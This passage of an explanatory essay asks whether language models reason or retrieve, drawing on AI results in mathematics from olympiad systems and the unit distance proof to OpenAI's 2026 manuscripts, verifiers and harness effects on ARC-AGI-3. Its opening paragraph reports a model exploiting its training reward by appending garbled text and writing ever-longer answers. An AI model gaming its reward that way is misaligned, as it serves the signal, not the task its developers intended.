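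The details of the reward can have large effects. Tang and colleagues' model kept adding garbled text after its answer when the format was loosely defined, and they fixed this by requiring it to stop. Their first method of adding up the training signal favoured long answers, so the model wrote more and more even on problems it already solved every time. They later changed the calculation to control length. These choices affected the length and layout of the model's answers, but none specified a step in solving a problem.

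A designer could go further and reward the model only for writing the same steps as forward chaining, in the same order. This would prescribe a method, but the model might still not learn to follow it reliably. By contrast, when a program is compiled into a transformer's weights or a harness calls a theorem prover, a machine executes a procedure that a person wrote.

Ruis and colleagues' results suggest that the models learned the formula for a slope from textbooks and programs that people wrote, so this evidence does not show that language models invent their methods. But learning a formula from a text is different from being programmed with it, just as a textbook's author does not program the pupils who learn from the book.

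## Results on unsolved problems, with and without programmed reasoners

A model that learned its methods from human texts might solve only problems whose solutions resemble something in those texts. Unsolved problems test this because they have no known solution to copy. But a new proof is poor evidence about the procedure that produced it. The model may have used a learned algorithm, or a large collection of heuristics and many attempts. In some systems, a human-written program also does part of the deduction.

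It also takes an expert to know whether a problem is unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This literature search was useful, but GPT-5 didn't solve the problems itself.

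### Olympiad problems in formal language and in prose

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual competition in which school students have nine hours, over two days, to prove the answers to six problems. The problems are new, but the people who set them already know the solutions. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two systems that relied on programmed reasoners.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine starts from the facts about a diagram and applies rules of geometry until they yield nothing new, which is forward chaining with some algebra added. It gets stuck when a proof needs a point that is not in the diagram, so the language model proposes additions. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, one can add the midpoint D of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal those of triangle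 ACD, so the angles of the two triangles match.

Trieu Trinh and colleagues (2024) measured how much each part of the first AlphaGeometry contributed. On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the explicitly programmed engine alone solved 14, nearly half. It solved 18 with handwritten rules for adding points and 25 with the trained language model instead, so the model made better suggestions than the rules.

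AlphaProof, the other system, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A trained network suggests steps, Lean rejects invalid ones, and a search program selects which approaches to pursue. Together, the two systems solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them.

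A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and reached the gold-medal score. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in prose within the students' time limit. According to a July 2025 post in the Lean community's chat archive, OpenAI's model used no tools, code, internet access or Lean, though it was unclear how much computation it had used. Google reported giving its model some general hints about olympiad problems and letting it explore several solutions in parallel.

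The problems, the models and the amount of computation all changed between the two years, so this is not a controlled comparison. But if the companies' accounts are right, a system can write olympiad proofs without using a programmed reasoner while it solves the problem.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model settled Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

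A row of n points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs at distance 1. A large square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Erdős got more pairs by using a longer distance in the same grid. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so most points have 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs.

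These repeated distances come from factorisation. The Gaussian integers are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor of each gives, among others,

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i
(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

which correspond to two different steps of length √65 across the grid. Multiplying by more primes of this kind gives more steps of equal length, but it also requires a larger grid. The best balance gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks to zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

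The model disproved the conjecture by replacing the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more steps of equal length (OpenAI, 2026). It used tools from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. For infinitely many n, the construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, with δ fixed and greater than zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this is small, n^(1 + δ) eventually exceeds the conjectured bound, because the extra exponent in that bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

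OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. It says the model is a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the problem as solved "in one shot". OpenAI published an abridged chain of thought, but in its announcement it did not include the prompt or say whether the model could run code, so programmed tools might have helped with calculations.

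OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians before announcing it. According to Noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper explaining the proof. They included the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, the combinatorialist Noga Alon, and Bloom, who had corrected the claim about GPT-5 seven months earlier.

This is strong evidence against the claim that models can only return stored solutions, because there was no proof to copy and the literature favoured the opposite answer. The model found tools in the literature that number theorists already knew well, but nobody had combined them in this way before. A defender of approximate retrieval could say that the model only retrieved the tools and fitted them together, but combining tools into a valid argument is much of what mathematicians mean by reasoning.

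The proof is much weaker evidence of a general procedure. On the scale from stored answers to general procedures, it rules out grade 1 (stored answers) for this problem, but it does not distinguish grade 2 (a collection of heuristics) from grade 3 (an algorithm for one task), because one success does not show how often the model fails on similar problems. Nobody has published an analysis of the model's internal states during the proof.

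*OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes an August remark in which Gowers asked why the most notable results that language models have proved tend to be examples or counterexamples. A possible reason is that a model can try many known constructions quickly and needs only one to work. If so, the success would owe more to breadth of knowledge than to depth of reasoning. Later claims fit this pattern less well.

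### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, which became GPT-6 Astra. Some are examples or counterexamples, such as a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups. Others cover every case, such as a formula for the largest volume that certain convex shapes can have in any number of dimensions. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all the solutions cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for another of its models. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The model translated each argument into Lean only afterwards, so by this account Lean checked the proofs but did not guide the search.

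Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof can be new even if it borrows ideas, as most human proofs do, but missing citations make it hard to judge how much of the argument the model contributed.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. OpenAI did not publish the prompts. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

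Verification was incomplete at the time of release and still was in late November:

- Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counted 162 of the 722 manuscripts as verified in Lean on 8 October.
- Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from 29 November, gives about 42% of the main results as formalised. This is a different count, since several manuscripts can concern one result.
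- A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others.

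Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model fails on. Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. If it did, it may have favoured questions that suited its methods.

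Independent benchmarks avoid some of these issues by fixing the questions beforehand. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Each is stated in Lean, and an AI system has a fixed budget for proving or disproving it.

A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement is true, but someone must still check that the statement means what the accompanying paper claims. OpenAI's model also produced a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find it, and formalisation and checking took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof does not match the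 written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean never checked the proof in the paper.

Infobae reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas to get its result, which the company denies. If the model had the main ideas in its data, the result is not evidence that it did more than retrieve them.

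OpenAI announced more results on 26 October, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logical problems always require very long computations. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes the company as saying that the disproof "was subsequently verified in Lean". OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, objects to the scope of this proof rather than its validity. He argues that it establishes only a weak form of existence, which the Millennium Prize rules exclude unless the solver also proves further properties.

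On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some easily defined polynomials are hard to compute. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three separate checking programs accepted Anthropic's Lean proof. There was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

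The next day OpenAI published a long preprint on the speed of matrix multiplication. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one of its intermediate steps appears to solve another problem, open since the early 1970s, about how many logic gates are needed to check a list for duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI had not announced this result and that nobody had confirmed it. If the result holds, the model derived a new theorem and used it as a premise in a chain of reasoning that led to another new result.

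### Code tools as symbolic reasoning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need help from programs that manipulate symbols. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that leading models did better when they could write and run Python code. Python manipulates symbols according to explicit rules, so Marcus concluded that companies had reintroduced symbolic reasoning under another name. Results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle support his view, since reasoning models failed to write out long lists of moves in *The Illusion of Thinking* but could write a program that printed them.

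His argument works against anyone who gives a neural network sole credit for a score it reached with tools. It is less convincing as an argument that reasoning needs an explicitly programmed algorithm, because "symbolic" covers programs that do very different amounts of the work:

| System | What people programmed | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Rules of geometry and the loop that applies them | Proposes new points and lines |
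| AlphaProof | The logic that checks each step, and the search | Proposes steps and judges which look promising |
| A model with a Python interpreter | A machine for running any program | Writes the program |
| OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model | No reasoning tools, by OpenAI's account | Writes the whole proof |

Unlike AlphaGeometry's engine, which has a method for proving theorems even without the network, a Python interpreter has no method for solving a problem until it receives a program. If the model writes that program, the interpreter executes a step-by-step procedure that no person wrote for that problem, though the model may have learned it from human code. The interpreter makes the execution reliable, but the choice of method still comes from the model's weights. This is different if the program calls a ready-made theorem prover, which already has its own method for finding proofs.

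The 2025 olympiad results address this more directly, since those models had no interpreter. Outsiders cannot confirm that for OpenAI's unreleased model, but in November 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached gold-medal level on the same problems. It writes proofs in prose and uses a language model, not Lean, to grade them. Solutions to the 2025 problems were already online by then, so its score is weaker evidence of solving new problems than the July scores are.

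Marcus could still answer that programmed checkers helped train many of these models, but the models don't use those checkers when they write their proofs.

### External verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, who regards language models as approximate retrievers, recommends a design called LLM-Modulo:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Verifiers check it. At least some of them are ordinary programs with an explicit model of the task.
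3. If a verifier finds a fault, the surrounding program sends the criticism back to the model, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when every verifier accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

If the verifiers are sound and cover every requirement, any plan they accept is correct, even if the model found it by guessing. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-4 with verifiers solved 82% of ordinary Blocks World problems within 15 rounds, compared with about a third on its own. It solved only about 10% when the wording of the problems was disguised.

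The low score on disguised problems limits how much of the system's success can be attributed to the verifier. The verifier worked as well as before, but it could only criticise the plans GPT-4 proposed, and few of them were good. An accepted answer can be trusted because the verifier has checked it, but the system still depends on the language model to produce a correct one.

Kambhampati's group insisted on external verifiers because GPT-4 was bad at judging its own plans. Later models are better at this. In July 2025 Yichen Huang and Lin Yang ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a loop in which it wrote a proof, looked for errors and corrected them. It solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. The same model had scored only about 31% in a separate evaluation by MathArena, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each problem. People wrote the loop, but it contained no rules of mathematics, and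 the model alone judged whether each step was valid.

A learned verifier, however, does not guarantee correctness. A sound verifier would catch the sign error that invalidated three of OpenAI's manuscripts, and Kambhampati is right that such systems need one if people are to rely on their output. Mathematicians need referees for the same reason, but this does not mean that a referee does an author's reasoning.

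### Robust Logic

*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) proposes building some logical structure into the language model itself. Valiant argues that learning theory explains why language models write fluent text, but that nothing comparable justifies trusting the text's content. His remedy is Robust Logic, a system for drawing conclusions from learned rules that may be wrong.

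In his example, Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue takes revenge on Bob. Before training, a preprocessing stage analyses the text and attaches labels to the people in it. Bob gets "insulted, first role" and Joe gets "insulted, second role". Sue and Joe get similar labels for "likes". From many such passages the network can learn a rule:

if x insulted y, and z likes y, then z takes revenge on x

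With the labels, the rule becomes a list of alternatives, each a combination of four labels at particular positions. Valiant proved in the 1980s that a machine can efficiently learn formulas of this type from examples. The labels lose some information, such as who insulted whom when a passage contains several insults.

The main advantage is a guarantee that the chance of a chained conclusion being wrong is at most the sum of the error rates of its rules. Two rules that are each 90% accurate therefore support a conclusion with at least 80% accuracy, provided that new cases resemble the training cases. The guarantee weakens quickly as rules are added. With ten such rules, it no longer ensures any accuracy, and keeping it at 80% over 20 rules would require each rule to be 99% accurate.

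Robust Logic would be partly programmed and partly learned, since people would design the labels and the form of the rules, and training would supply the rules themselves. Valiant's paper proposes this method but reports no language model trained with this labelling. He accepts that present models often produce text consistent with correct reasoning, but objects that they do so unreliably. His argument supports adding structure to get guarantees, but it does not show that a model without that structure cannot reason. OpenAI announced the unit distance proof eight days after the date on his paper.

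### One model with two scores

Surrounding code can greatly affect a model's results even when it contains no verifier or rules of logic. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

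The model was the same, so the harness accounts for the difference of 37.2 points. Context management determines what a model can still read from earlier in a game. If a model can no longer read its note about what a button does, it may have to rediscover this. Better context management can prevent that without encoding any of the game's rules. The extra code can therefore be described as improving the model's memory rather than adding a programmed reasoner, although deciding what to keep is part of solving a long problem, and people designed part of that process here.

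Most of the progress on the like-for-like measure came from changes in the models, since the best model at the test's release in March had scored about 0.5%. A harness may also help only models that are already good enough to use it, just as a verifier did little for GPT-4 on the disguised blocks. The credit therefore can't be split into 37% for the code and the rest for the model. Running several models with both harnesses would show whether weaker models gain less. If they gained as much as Astra did, the added code would be doing more of the problem-solving than its description suggests.
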